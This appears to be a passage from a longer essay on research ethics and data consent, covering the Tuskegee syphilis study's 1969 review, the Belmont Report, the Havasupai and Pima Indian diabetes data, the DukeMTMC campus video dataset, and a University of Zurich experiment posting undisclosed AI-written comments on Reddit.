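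The others favored continuing. J. Lawton Smith, an eye specialist who had used the men's data in his own research, told them, "You will never have another study like this; take advantage of it." Sencer decided to continue the study. He saw no money in the federal budget for treatment, and he couldn't work out how to honor the promise of burial payments if the study closed. He also opposed raising those payments, because that might cause dissent in the community.

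Defenders of the study have argued that penicillin was useless to these men even by 1950. Katz thought this dispute was irrelevant because the researchers never told the men that treatment was available, and so never let them choose. That seems right, especially for the 1969 meeting, where the experts spent most of their time on a medical question that each man could have discussed with his own doctor.

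The committee also had little scientific reason to continue the study. According to Kiser's memo, almost all the men with syphilis had received some treatment, some men in the comparison group had caught the disease, and doctors had probably misdiagnosed heart damage in others. The study could therefore no longer show much about untreated syphilis. In July 1970 Anne Yobs, a research chief at the CDC, recommended closing it. Two months later James Lucas, another CDC official, conceded that nothing learned from it would prevent or cure a single case of infectious syphilis. He still recommended continuing the study, which had 149 surviving subjects.

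### Did the local doctors agree?

According to Katz, the committee took comfort in thinking that "good liaison with the local medical society" would spare it from having to answer critics. Sencer sent two advisers to Alabama to speak to the county health officer and the Macon County Medical Society, whose members by then were almost all Black.

Accounts of what followed conflict. An older CDC timeline, which the University of South Florida reproduced in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Study*, lists official support from the local chapters of both national medical associations, one of them the association of Black physicians, but it is weak evidence because it misdates the first press reports by two years. Jones also wrote that the society gave its approval. But S. H. Settler, the society's secretary in 1969, recalled that nobody had asked the society for approval and that treatment had not come up,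 according to the Los Angeles Times article *Foster Nomination Is Hit by Flap Over Syphilis Study*.

The society's president that year, Luther McRae, remembered a discussion of the study at which at least one member looked dismayed and said nothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctor Says Foster Attended Earlier Talk on Syphilis Test* (1995). The minutes have disappeared, and McRae and Settler were both speaking 26 years later, during a political fight over the nomination of a former colleague as Surgeon General. The White House released Settler's statement, and an anti-abortion group opposed to the nominee released McRae's.

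Even if the society did agree, its members were doctors, not the men in the study or their families. The CDC treated the society's goodwill as protection from criticism, and there is no record of anyone asking the patients.

### How far the comparison with today's boards goes

The 1969 committee was not an institutional review board. The director of the agency running the study convened the committee and made the decision, an official in charge of the study presented the evidence, and a representative of the funder attended. The committee had no list of criteria the study had to meet. A plan to deceive sick men and keep them from an effective drug would almost certainly fail the Common Rule's criteria.

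The case shows that qualified people can review a study, hear the decisive objection from one of their own members and still let grave harm continue. The reviewers asked whether the study was still useful and whether it would embarrass the agency, but hardly any of them asked what the men would want. This doesn't show that a modern board would make the same decision.

Adding a Black member to the review panel might have helped, but it would not have guaranteed a different outcome. Black doctors and nurses worked on the study, and the burial money passed through the Tuskegee Institute. Reverby suggests that this may have reassured the directors of the fund that paid for the burials that racism was not involved.

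### How the study ended

Buxtun finally took the story to a friend at the Associated Press, Edith Lederer, whose editor passed it to Jean Heller, a more experienced reporter. Heller's article reached front pages on July 26, 1972. In August the government appointed an advisory panel of nine people, five of them Black. The panel recommended stopping the study in October, and in November Merlin DuVal, the Assistant Secretary for Health, ordered the CDC to end it. By Brandt's count, 74 of the men with syphilis were still alive. The government settled their lawsuit in 1974 for $10 million.

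The panel judged the study "ethically unjustified", mainly because the men had not given informed consent and the researchers should have given them penicillin. Brandt thought the panel had overlooked the worst wrong. It had written as if the men had volunteered for an experiment, when letters in the National Archives prove that the doctors lied to them from the start. Katz, a panel member, came closer in his separate statement, writing that the researchers had "exploited, manipulated, and deceived" the men.

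### The National Research Act and the Belmont Report

Senate hearings on the study followed, and on July 12, 1974, President Nixon signed the National Research Act. The act required institutions that applied for federal health research grants to have review boards. It also set up a national commission to identify the ethical principles that should govern research on people. *The Belmont Report* (1979), named after the Maryland conference center where the commission worked on it, sets out three principles and pairs each with a practical requirement.

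| Principle | What it asks of researchers | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Let people decide for themselves, and protect those who are less able to | Informed consent |
| Beneficence | Do not harm people; make the benefits as large and the risks as small as possible | Assessment of risks and benefits |
| Justice | Share the burdens and benefits of research fairly | Selection of subjects |

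The Tuskegee researchers violated all three principles, but the commission discussed the study under justice, where it asked, "Who ought to receive the benefits of research and bear its burdens?" Syphilis affected people of every race and income, but the Public Health Service had studied its untreated course only in poor Black men from the rural South. The commission wanted researchers to check whether they were choosing a group for reasons related to the problem being studied, or because its members were easy to reach, dependent or easy to manipulate.

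The commission considered whether subjects were chosen fairly across society as well as within individual studies. Researchers may each treat their subjects fairly and still, as a whole, keep drawing on the same groups. The commission also thought that people who already carry heavy burdens should not be the first choice for more, and that publicly funded research should not rely on groups who are unlikely to benefit from the results. A team that records speakers from a poor minority because they will accept low pay, and then sells a product they cannot afford, would have difficulty satisfying either principle.

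The Common Rule later adopted part of the Belmont Report's idea of justice by requiring that subjects be selected equitably. But the commission that wrote the report had also said that research can put families, particular groups and society at large at risk, and that the public needs to recognize longer-term risks. The Common Rule's provision on long-range effects excludes many of these risks from a board's review.

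## Havasupai blood samples and the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset

Two Native American communities in Arizona took part in diabetes research, and scientists later used their samples and data for work unrelated to diabetes. The Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people who live mostly at the bottom of the Grand Canyon, gave blood to Arizona State University (ASU) and sued when they learned how it had been used. The Akimel O'odham of the Gila River reservation, whom scientists long called the Pima, let a US government institute examine them for more than forty years. Measurements from 768 of the women became one of the standard datasets for practicing machine learning. Both are cases of secondary use, and US rules exempt much secondary use from full review.

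### A diabetes project with a schizophrenia grant

Drabiak-Syed reported in *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* (2010) that diabetes affected about 45% of Havasupai men and half of the women. In 1989 tribal members asked John Martin, an Arizona State University anthropologist who had worked with them since 1963, for help. Martin recruited Therese Markow, then the university's only human geneticist, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. According to the Arizona Court of Appeals in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), Martin told her the tribe would probably not be interested in schizophrenia research but did not rule it out.

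Much of what is known about the next few years comes from Stephen Hart, a Phoenix lawyer who investigated the project in 2003 under an agreement between the tribe and the university. ASU paid him, and one of the tribe's lawyers thought he had softened his report in the university's favor, which makes his findings against the university somewhat more credible. *Indian Givers*, a 2004 Phoenix New Times investigation, adds dates and titles from the records.

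| Date | What the researchers and the board did | What the tribe heard |
|---|---|---|
| September 1989 | Markow applied to a schizophrenia charity for money to study the disease in the Havasupai | Nothing about the application |
| March 1990 | Martin, Markow and a nutrition professor presented their plans to the Tribal Council | The agenda listed a "diabetes" project, which the council approved unanimously |
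| May 1990 | The charity awarded Markow $92,880 | Nothing about the award |
| Summer 1990 | Kevin Zuerlein, a young psychiatrist, helped collect blood from about 100 people by day and searched the village clinic's files for signs of schizophrenia at night | A talk about diabetes that mentioned schizophrenia in passing, and nothing about the files |
| January and March 1991 | ASU's review board approved a schizophrenia study in January, and studies of diabetes and of stress after a flood in March | The council did not hear about the schizophrenia study |
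| 1991–1994 | Daniel Benyshek, a graduate student, collected more blood | That the samples were for diabetes research |

Zuerlein said he had a "mandate" from Markow to look for schizophrenia and thought she had permission for the file searches. Markow denied instructing him to do this. Officials of the Indian Health Service, the federal agency that ran the clinic, said nobody there would have allowed the searches. Zuerlein found no unusual amount of mental illness. Markow had written in her grant application that 7% of the tribe had schizophrenia, compared with 1% elsewhere, but health service officials knew of no study that could have produced the 7% figure.

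### What the university's board approved

The board gave its first approval after a full summer of blood collection, for a project on schizophrenia, not diabetes, titled "Schizophrenia: A Genetic Model". In a 1987 pamphlet, the board's coordinator had told researchers to give their consent forms the same title as the project they filed. The Havasupai forms were headed "Medical Genetics at Havasupai", which matched none of the three approved titles.

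A board reviewer could have asked where the blood for a schizophrenia study would come from, what the donors had been told, and whether the Tribal Council knew. The risk of stigma was also plain from the proposal, because the study concerned one disease in one small, named tribe. Bill Freeman, a former research director of the Indian Health Service, told Phoenix New Times that no one wants to be known as the "crazy tribe".

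The later research on ancestry seems to have had no such review. Markow sent samples to scientists at other institutions, including Stanford University and a commercial laboratory, and none of them asked the tribe or a review board for permission to use the samples. Drabiak-Syed also found that Markow's laboratory departed from the procedures on file with the board. One form allowed only data without identifiers to leave the project, but a doctoral student received samples with identifiers and could consult the notebooks that linked codes to names.

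A datasheet could have accurately described the schizophrenia data as "IRB approved" without mentioning that the approval came after the first hundred people had given blood, or that those people believed they were helping with diabetes research.

### Two readings of one consent form

In 1990, more than 100 people signed a form that did not limit the research to diabetes. The stated purpose was to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", and the form listed better treatment of diseases in the signer's family and tribe as a possible benefit.

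Markow argued that the signatures covered her research. According to Bommersbach's 2008 magazine article *havasupai blood samples*, she told Hart that the diabetes work was part of a wider medical genetics project on any disease affecting the tribe. She also stated under oath that researchers had read donors a script, quoted in the Arizona Board of Regents' *Joint Answering Brief* (2007), that included the sentence "Many of these diseases, such as diabetes, schizophrenia, depression, are complicated". In 2010 she said that she had been "doing good science" and that the review board had approved the studies before people signed, though the dates Hart established contradict her claim about the approval.

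Some outsiders took her side. Ken Iserson, who directed a bioethics program at the University of Arizona, thought the form was fine and asked whether people in Supai, the tribe's village, were really so isolated that they could not understand it.

The Havasupai objected that they had asked for help with diabetes and had given blood only for that. The *Tilousi opening brief* (2008), filed for individual members of the tribe, calls them "unwitting research subjects". Most of the signers had not finished high school, and many could barely read English. Hart interviewed the people involved and found that only Markow and Zuerlein thought the project went beyond diabetes. He concluded that most likely "the donors understood this to be a diabetes project only."

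Markow and the donors could both point to the same form. Markow relied on its words, and schizophrenia is certainly a behavioral or medical disorder. The donors relied on the circumstances in which they signed: the tribe's own request, the council meeting, the nutrition classes that ASU gave Havasupai women that summer, and what the collectors told them. Somebody who has asked for help with diabetes will naturally take "medical disorders" to mean diabetes. Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better* explains that a signed form is evidence of an agreement but not the whole agreement.

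The same article accepts that the wording would permit all the later studies. That reading seems too broad, because whether the tribe's ancestors came from Asia is not a question about the cause of any disorder. The Tribal Council made this point in 2003, when it objected to research "unrelated to diabetes or any other medical disorder".

The form also covers only some of the blood samples. After a clinic worker told Benyshek that people were wary of signing documents, he asked only for spoken consent, which he later admitted was a mistake. Markow said that Benyshek had collected written forms and that movers had lost them. Benyshek's account is more believable because he had little reason to invent a mistake of his own. People who first gave blood between 1991 and 1994 therefore probably signed no form, and the best evidence of what they agreed to is Benyshek's explanation, which was about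 diabetes. Markow's defense is reasonable for schizophrenia research on the 1990 samples but very weak for migration research on the later ones.

### Discovery, lawsuits and settlement

ASU received a warning six years before the tribe found out. In April 1997 Chris Armstrong, a former doctoral student of Markow's, wrote to university officials about the schizophrenia research. He said Markow had told him to lie about it to Rex Tilousi, a tribal leader visiting the laboratory. Markow denied this, but Tilousi remembered the visit as Armstrong did. Nancy Tribbensee, a university lawyer and non-voting member of the review board, replied that she had found no evidence to support Armstrong's allegations.

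That same month Martin wrote to the Tribal Council to report on the diabetes project. He mentioned that a student had studied genes possibly involved in schizophrenia, and assured the council that Markow had gone no further because tribal members were not interested. The university's lawyers later argued that this letter had revealed enough in 1997 to start the 180-day period in which Arizona requires people to give notice of a claim against a public body.

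In early 2003 Martin learned that another student, Daniel Garrigan, was about to defend a dissertation that used Havasupai blood, and invited Carletta Tilousi, a tribal member, to attend. Garrigan described how the tribe's ancestors had migrated from Asia. Tilousi asked whether he had permission to use the samples, and he answered that, to his knowledge, he did not. In May the Tribal Council banished ASU's professors and employees from the reservation. By then, researchers had published 23 papers, articles and dissertations that used the blood, 15 of them on schizophrenia, inbreeding or migration.

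The Havasupai Tribe and 52 of its members sued in 2004. A federal court dismissed the claim about consent, reasoning that the donors knew they were agreeing to a blood draw and that their consent to this physical contact stood even if researchers had obtained it by fraud. The court also held that the federal rules on informed consent give research subjects no right to sue. Drabiak-Syed criticized the court for treating the blood draw as all that the donors had agreed to, arguing that someone who lets another person open one letter has not given permission to read the rest of the mail.

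A state judge then dismissed the remaining claims because the notices of claim did not explain the sums demanded, including the tribe's $50 million. The Court of Appeals reversed that decision in November 2008. In April 2010 ASU agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 tribal members (Mello and Wolf, 2010, *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*). ASU also had to return the samples, end any board approvals for research on them, and list the institutions that had received them. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the consent was valid, and the case set no legal precedent, as the Embryo Project Encyclopedia notes.

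### What the Havasupai lost

The migration research contradicted the tribe's belief that its people originated in the Grand Canyon. Carletta Tilousi said that the researchers had "challenged our identity and our origins with our own blood". The tribal chairman, Don Watahomigie, worried that others could tell the Havasupai they were not native to their land. This is a clear case of group harm, because a conclusion about the tribe's ancestry applies equally to members who never gave blood.

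The Havasupai bury a dead person's possessions so that the person can travel to the spirit world, and families feared that relatives whose blood was still in a laboratory could not make the journey. Dennie Wescogame, who had helped collect the samples in the clinic, felt he had unknowingly betrayed his people.

Some members stopped using the village clinic. Watahomigie told Bommersbach that 20 people were on dialysis because they had put off seeking care. That number comes from one side of a lawsuit, and diabetes was already spreading before the project began, so it is hard to know how many would have needed dialysis anyway. But lawyers for individual members had reported fear of the clinic as early as August 2003. The tribe also halted all medical research in Supai, including a new diabetes and nutrition project that might have helped.

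ASU did at least some of the genetic diabetes research it promised, although members of the tribe have said it never did. According to Martin's 1997 letter, the team tested 217 people, found 26 with high blood sugar who had no diagnosis, and gave them their results at home. Markow's laboratory also looked for a gene variant thought to cause early diabetes, and did not find that it had this effect in the Havasupai. Scientists had first reported the link in the Pima, whose data computer scientists had already begun to use.

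### The Gila River diabetes study

The Akimel O'odham, or River People, farmed the Gila River valley for centuries using irrigation canals. The name Pima is said to come from a phrase meaning "I don't know", their answer to Spanish settlers' questions. *Digital Natives* (Radin, 2017) traces the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset back through their history. In the 1870s and 1880s, upstream farmers diverted the river, and famine followed. An anthropologist who visited in 1901 and 1902 wrote to his superior that he could get specimens and information only because people were starving. The government later sent canned and processed food. Early in the twentieth century, a scientist found only one case of diabetes on the reservation, but by 1990 its people had the highest recorded rate of type 2 diabetes of any geographically defined population.

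Researchers from what is now the National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases came to the reservation in 1963 to survey arthritis and were surprised by the amount of diabetes. In 1965 they began a study with the Indian Health Service, asking every resident aged five or older to come for an examination about every two years. They planned to continue for ten years but stayed for more than forty, and they examined over 90% of the people on the reservation at least once.

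### How 768 women became a practice dataset

In 1988 researchers from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Johns Hopkins University took records from this study to test a learning algorithm called ADAP, an early neural network. They wanted to know whether it could forecast which patients would develop diabetes within five years. They used the records of 768 women aged 21 or over, with eight measurements for each:

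- number of pregnancies
- blood glucose two hours after a sugary drink
- diastolic blood pressure
- thickness of the skin fold on the upper arm
- insulin level
- body mass index
- a score for diabetes in the family
- age

The researchers trained the algorithm on 576 of the cases, and it correctly predicted 76% of the other 192. They said they chose this population because its members lived on a reservation and were easy to identify, scientists had studied them continuously since 1965, there were standard criteria for diagnosing diabetes, and the data were already well tested. Long and intensive study had made the community convenient to study again, a pattern the Belmont commission had warned about nine years earlier.

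The family score combines the diabetes history of parents, grandparents, siblings, aunts, uncles and cousins into a single number, so the dataset contains information about many people who are not among the 768.

Vincent Sigillito, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, donated the file in 1990 to a repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), which David Aha and other graduate students had set up in 1987 so that researchers could compare algorithms on the same data. Aha told Radin that the Pima file became popular because it was small, came as a simple table and dealt with a subject that seemed important. Its missing values added to its appeal because they made it resemble real data. Programmers used it to test many kinds of methods, including some that later helped predict manhole fires in New York. By March 2017 people had viewed its page nearly 260,000 times, up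 from about 90,000 two years before.

### What the community received and lost

Participants in the study received medical care and, from the 1990s, $50, transport and a meal for each round of tests. In 1996 the NIH funded its first large prevention program on the reservation, after critics complained that decades of observation had brought the community no direct benefit. That year the institute published a pamphlet praising the Pima for "giving a great gift to the world". Doctors learned much of what they know about type 2 diabetes from the study, but rates of diabetes and obesity on the reservation had not noticeably fallen by the turn of the century.

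Radin argues that the community lost control. She quotes its lieutenant governor, Richard Narcia, who testified to the US Senate in 2000 that his people had lost "direct control over intervention in and treatment of serious diseases". She sees the participants as unpaid workers whose effort made the dataset valuable while researchers took the credit. The repository's practices support her point about credit. Aha accepted some medical datasets only on condition that users cite them accurately, and the site thanked scientists as donors, not patients. If donors could require a citation, they could also have required users to consult the community or use the data only for certain purposes.

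There is less evidence about what the Akimel O'odham think of the dataset. Radin asked for interviews in 2015, but the community's health committee did not reply. She treats the silence as a legitimate refusal and connects it to a 2009 ordinance that gives the community its own say over health research. The ordinance was partly a response to the reuse of other tribes' tissue without consent, probably including the Havasupai case. It requires researchers to explain "Who shall own the data", but it does not mention the dataset's 768 records. The history of the study and the community's general wish for control are documented, but its objection to this dataset is a reasonable inference.

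There is also no evidence that the practice exercises hurt anyone. An engineer who tests an algorithm on the file before applying it to manholes learns nothing about the Akimel O'odham and publishes no claim about them. A student who trains a diabetes classifier is slightly closer to the data's original purpose. Within machine learning, Lorenza Saitta and Filippo Neri made a different complaint in 1998, that the habit of testing on ready-made data left out the people who would use the results. A defender of open data could fairly say that the file has taught many beginners without harming its subjects. Radin would answer that nobody asked the subjects whether they wanted to provide that benefit.

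### What the file's description leaves out

UCI has since withdrawn the dataset, but copies remain on other sites. Anyone who posts a copy with the old description also passes on its gaps. The UCI page, which Radin reproduced in 2017, identified the diabetes institute as the source and Sigillito as the donor, explained the eight measurements, and stated that all the patients were women of Pima heritage aged at least 21. That is enough to train a classifier. It leaves these questions open:

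- What did the women agree to when they came for their examinations, and did they sign anything?
- Did a review board consider the 1988 extraction or the 1990 release, and what did it decide?
- Did anyone ask the Gila River Indian Community?
- Can a woman, or her family, have her record removed?
- Are there uses that the community would not accept?

Radin's history does not settle these questions either. The study began nine years before the National Research Act required review boards, and a board today would probably exempt the reuse of records without names from review. The lack of a consent statement therefore doesn't prove that the researchers broke a rule. The file doesn't identify individual women, but it does identify them as Pima, so its anonymity doesn't protect the Pima from harm as a group.

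Researchers connected to the same institute now treat similar data more cautiously. *Secular trends and determinants of ad libitum energy intake*, a study that ran from 1999 to 2020, describes its datasets as "not readily available" because Indigenous Americans of Southwestern heritage took part. Anyone who wants the data has to write to the institute. The paper does not name the community.

### Broad consent and the question of control

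The Havasupai case became a standard example of the difficulty with broad consent. A consent form that lists one purpose protects participants, but researchers must find them again for each new purpose. Broader consent avoids this, but participants cannot know what future research they are agreeing to. Mello and Wolf thought the settlement left open what counts as adequate consent when researchers store samples for later, possibly unrelated studies.

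Stanford Law School suggests a consent form that lets people choose between allowing any research, research on one disease, or nothing beyond the current study. Early research suggested that people better understand what they have agreed to when they have such options. The recorded choices would also help researchers who receive the data later and never heard what the collectors said. Grady and colleagues (2015), quoted in NIH's teaching slides *Arizona State University Case*, proposed excluding sensitive topics such as human evolution or ancestry for some groups. The San people of southern Africa went further in 2017 with a code of ethics that refuses broad consent.

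Either kind of form would probably have prevented most of the Havasupai dispute if the researchers had respected it. Martin already knew in 1989 that the tribe was unlikely to want schizophrenia research, and a tick box would have recorded the donors' own answer.

Better consent forms would have helped much less with the Pima dataset. Nobody in 1965 could have listed "testing algorithms" as an option, and many participants might have ticked it if someone had. Each woman's signature would still not have given the community a say in where the file went, or a share in what others gained from it, because those are decisions for a group. In the 1990s the Human Genome Diversity Project, an effort to sample DNA from peoples around the world, proposed asking groups as well as individuals for consent. Tribal review boards now apply a similar idea to new research.

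The Pima data would also be harder to take back than the Havasupai samples. ASU could return the blood in its freezers and list the laboratories that had received samples. UCI could delete its own copy of the Pima file, but neither UCI nor the diabetes institute can recall the copies already downloaded.

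## The DukeMTMC campus video dataset and its broken protocol

In the Havasupai case, the university's review board approved a schizophrenia study only after researchers had begun collecting blood. At Duke University in North Carolina, the board approved a plan for filming people that limited where the researchers could film and who could get the videos. The researchers broke both limits, and the board investigated only after press reports in 2019, five years after the filming.

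The "MTMC" in DukeMTMC stands for "multi-target, multi-camera", the problem of following many people as they move from one camera's view to another's.

### What the cameras recorded

*Performance Measures and a Data Set for Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking* (Ristani, Solera and colleagues, 2016) describes 85 minutes of high-definition video from each of eight fixed cameras on the campus, recorded between lectures, when the most people were walking about. The videos have more than 2 million frames and show over 2,700 people, more than all earlier datasets of this kind combined. Five annotators spent a year marking where each pedestrian went, and software filled in the frames between their marks. The files contain a box around each person, a position on the ground, and a number that stays the same from camera to camera, but no names.

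Other sources give different numbers of people. The 2016 paper lists 2,834 in a table, but the team's later work usually mentions about 2,000. In *Duke MTMC Dataset* (2021), Adam Harvey, who investigates how face datasets spread, counted only 1,812 in the annotation file. He also concluded from the timestamps that the team probably filmed on the afternoon of March 14, 2014.

The team, three at Duke and two at an Italian university, wanted a shared test for tracking software and a better way to score it. Their paper explains the scoring with an example in which airport security staff follow a suspect from the lobby to the gate. One tracker loses him at the checkpoint and gives him a new number from then on, so it is right about him 67% of the time. Another keeps switching between two numbers but is right 83% of the time. Older scoring methods ranked the first tracker higher because it switched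 only once. The new method ranks the second higher because it is more likely to show police where the man is when he reaches the gate.

Ristani and colleagues named "sports, security, or surveillance" as applications for their measures. The National Science Foundation and the US Army Research Office funded the work. Readers of the paper in 2016 could have expected people who build surveillance systems to want the videos.

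### What the board had approved

Michael Schoenfeld, then Duke's vice president for public affairs, described the review in the student newspaper The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019). The board had approved a study in a "defined indoor space", with the dataset available to other researchers only on request. The team filmed outdoors and put the files on a public website. Schoenfeld called this a "significant deviation from the approved protocol". The site went offline on April 25, 2019.

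Carlo Tomasi, the computer science professor who led the laboratory, confirmed both departures in a letter to the newspaper, *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019). He wrote that he had "genuinely thought" he was following the board's guidelines. As the board had directed, his team put up posters at every entrance to the recording area, describing the research and giving contact details for anyone who wanted their data erased, but nobody asked for this. Tomasi apologized to the people he had recorded and did not blame the board, because he had failed to consult it when he should have.

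The lack of erasure requests is weak evidence that people agreed. To object, a passerby had to notice a poster, stop to read it, understand what the team would do with the video, and then write or call. The Duke Chronicle's *You asked about the Duke data set study* (2019) reports that the newspaper could not obtain a picture of the posters and that Tomasi did not mention consent forms. Readers who wanted to know whether they were in the videos got no answer, since it was unclear whether anyone had a list. Harvey pointed out that the cameras had filmed students entering the university chapel, which may reveal something about their religion.

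The open release probably did more damage than the outdoor filming. Schoenfeld told the newspaper that outdoor areas of the campus are public and that anyone there can be photographed. People there can hardly expect privacy in the Common Rule's sense, so a board might well have allowed the filming if Tomasi had asked. If the laboratory had shared the files only on request, it would have known who had them. It could have refused some requests, and in 2019 it could have asked the recipients to delete their copies. Instead, Schoenfeld had to say of the people who downloaded the data, "We have no way of knowing how it was used".

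The 2016 paper lists DukeMTMC's scene as "Outdoor" in a table comparing it with earlier datasets. Anyone who had checked that table against the approved plan could have seen the problem two and a half years before the site closed.

### Documented uses and suspected ones

Harvey and the technologist Jules LaPlace searched for published papers that used the videos and checked where the researchers worked. The Duke Chronicle reported that they verified 143 citations from China, 47.8% of the world total, and 57 from the United States.

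Some of these users made surveillance equipment or worked for armed forces. Harvey listed papers linked to the Chinese companies Megvii, SenseTime, SenseNets, Hikvision and CloudWalk, and to two Chinese military universities. He also listed American users, including Microsoft, IBM, the Department of Homeland Security and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. One of the papers he linked to Megvii, *Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking by Hierarchical Clustering* (2017), describes a tracker that finds each person in the Duke videos, records their appearance, joins the sightings into a path, and matches paths across cameras. The Duke team had released the data for this task.

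The link to the surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, is less direct. In April 2019 a New York Times article on the tracking and profiling of Uyghurs named five companies that had supplied Chinese police with facial recognition software. Four of them (Megvii, SenseTime, Hikvision and CloudWalk) had also used the Duke videos of students, or datasets derived from them, in research. Neither Harvey nor the student newspaper traced a product that police used on Uyghurs back to the videos, so that connection is not established. But the lack of evidence is little reassurance, because companies seldom disclose which data went into a product.

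Tomasi wrote that he had never worked on facial recognition and had no interest in finding out who people were. This is a fair description of his methods, since matching a pedestrian between cameras, which researchers call person re-identification, needs neither a name nor a clear view of the face. But his statement doesn't address the worry about surveillance, which his team had named as an application. *DukeMTMC4ReID*, which presented a dataset derived from his, attributed the growth of re-identification research to its "broad use in security and surveillance applications". Other researchers reused the images for QMUL-SurvFace, a face recognition dataset funded partly by a supplier to police forces.

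Harvey did not treat this as a Chinese problem, writing that Chinese companies' reasons for using the videos "are technically no different" from those of users in the United States and Europe. The people most at risk from better tracking software are the ones police choose to follow, and few of them were ever filmed at Duke. Duke's board could have enforced every term of its approval without considering the risk to them, because the long-range-effects rule puts that risk outside a board's responsibilities.

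### Use after the withdrawal

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan measured what the withdrawal achieved in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021). They studied three popular datasets of faces and people: DukeMTMC; Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, which went offline in April 2019; and Labeled Faces in the Wild, which remained available.

They first searched papers about each dataset for the names of derived datasets and models. They then used an academic search engine to collect the papers that cited the original or its most-cited derivatives, which gave 1,393 papers for DukeMTMC. They sampled 275 of these, spread across the years of publication, and one of them read each paper to see which data it had actually used. They examined 946 papers across the three datasets.

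"Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship" identifies seven datasets derived from DukeMTMC. In its sample, papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawal, used DukeMTMC or one of its derivatives 73 times. The sample covered a fifth of the papers, so the full number of uses is probably around 365. Only one of the 73 uses involved the original files, while 63 involved DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of pictures of single pedestrians cut from the videos for re-identification research. Making it took little work, because the Duke team had already drawn the boxes and a program could do the cutting.

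Some of the researchers counted in the 2020 figures had probably started their work before April 2019, and others may never have heard about the withdrawal, so the figures don't show that all of them ignored it. But Peng and colleagues had no way to find every derived dataset, so they regarded their counts as underestimates. Their earlier blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, counted at least 135 papers that used the data and came out after June 2019, some of them at the most prestigious conferences in the field. At least 116 of these papers relied on derived datasets.

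The way the dataset was withdrawn may have contributed to its continued use. The website disappeared, and Tomasi apologized in a student newspaper that a doctoral student in another country was unlikely to read. Neither the university nor the team publicly asked other researchers to stop using the data. Peng and colleagues found three people asking on Reddit where they could still get the files, one of whom knew about the privacy investigation. The makers of Tiny Images, another dataset, asked people to stop using it and delete their copies when they withdrew it over offensive labels.

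The license did not help much either. It allowed anyone to copy and adapt the videos for non-commercial purposes. Peng and colleagues checked four derived datasets and found that all of them had kept this restriction, with no clear evidence of commercial use. But a license that forbids only commercial use does not stop armies and police forces from using the data.

Two of the derived datasets were still available when Peng and colleagues checked. One of them, DukeMTMC-VideoReID, still has an entry in the Papers with Code dataset directory. The entry describes 4,832 video clips of 1,812 people and includes the note "This dataset has been retracted," but it doesn't show whether anyone can still download the clips.

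### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A more recent case shows that researchers can also ask for a review board's advice and then depart from it. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, their accounts posted more than a thousand AI-written comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The researchers did not tell the forum's members. Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

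The faculty's ethics committee had reviewed the project in 2024. A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that the project concerned AI's potential to reduce polarization in political debate, and that the forum experiment was one of its four studies. The university told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that the committee had warned the researchers the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions were "not legally binding". The researchers did not follow the recommendations, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025).

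The researchers defended the experiment when the Reddit forum's moderators made it public in April 2025. They said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless, and that telling members about the AI would have made the study impossible. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments, but thought the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators replied that they often help researchers who ask first, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, saw damage to the forum as a whole, because members may no longer trust that they are arguing with people. This is a modest group harm, and it also affects members who never received one of the comments.

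The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It first told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that stopping publication would be disproportionate. Within days, the researchers decided not to publish, the university promised stricter review, and Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. A US review board's decision would have been binding, but that helps only if the board knows what the researchers are doing, and Duke's board apparently did not.

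### Approval covers a plan

After approving a study, a review board usually learns about a change only if the researchers report it or somebody outside complains. Duke's board could have stopped two decisions by Tomasi's team, about where to film and how to release the files, but it heard about neither. Other people then made the derived datasets and ran the companies' experiments without needing anything from Duke.

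Boards often have no routine reason to re-examine a study after their initial review. In 2019, after a limited review, Purdue University told two of its researchers that their study, "Video analytics for safety, security, and privacy", was exempt (Purdue University, 2019). The memo's space for the date of an administrative check-in contains only dashes, though the researchers had to notify the board when the study closed.

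Boards could not realistically send someone to watch every camera, but Duke's board could have caught the breaches by asking to see the paper and the download page before the release. Even a quick reader would have noticed the outdoor scenes and the missing request form.

Peng and colleagues would spread the work more widely, arguing that people who are not to blame for a harm may still be well placed to reduce it. They say dataset makers should track how others use their files and, where the risk is greater, decide on each request for access. Conferences should make authors check whether a dataset has been retracted, and could review plans for new datasets before data collection begins. Some dataset makers objected that their work already earns little credit and that more duties would put people off. Peng and colleagues acknowledged this tension and suggested rewarding the work better. Their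 advice on access is close to the condition that Duke's board had set years earlier. The board had chosen a sensible safeguard and lacked only a way to find out that nobody had applied it.

### What an accurate datasheet would have disclosed

The Duke team could not have filled in a datasheet in 2016, because Gebru and colleagues first circulated a draft of the idea eighteen months after the dataset's release. If the form had existed, accurate answers would have been roughly as follows.

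| Datasheet question | Accurate answer for DukeMTMC |
|---|---|
| Did any ethical review take place, and what were the outcomes? | Duke's board approved filming in a defined indoor space and access on request. The team filmed outdoors and let anyone download the files. It did not consult the board about either change. |
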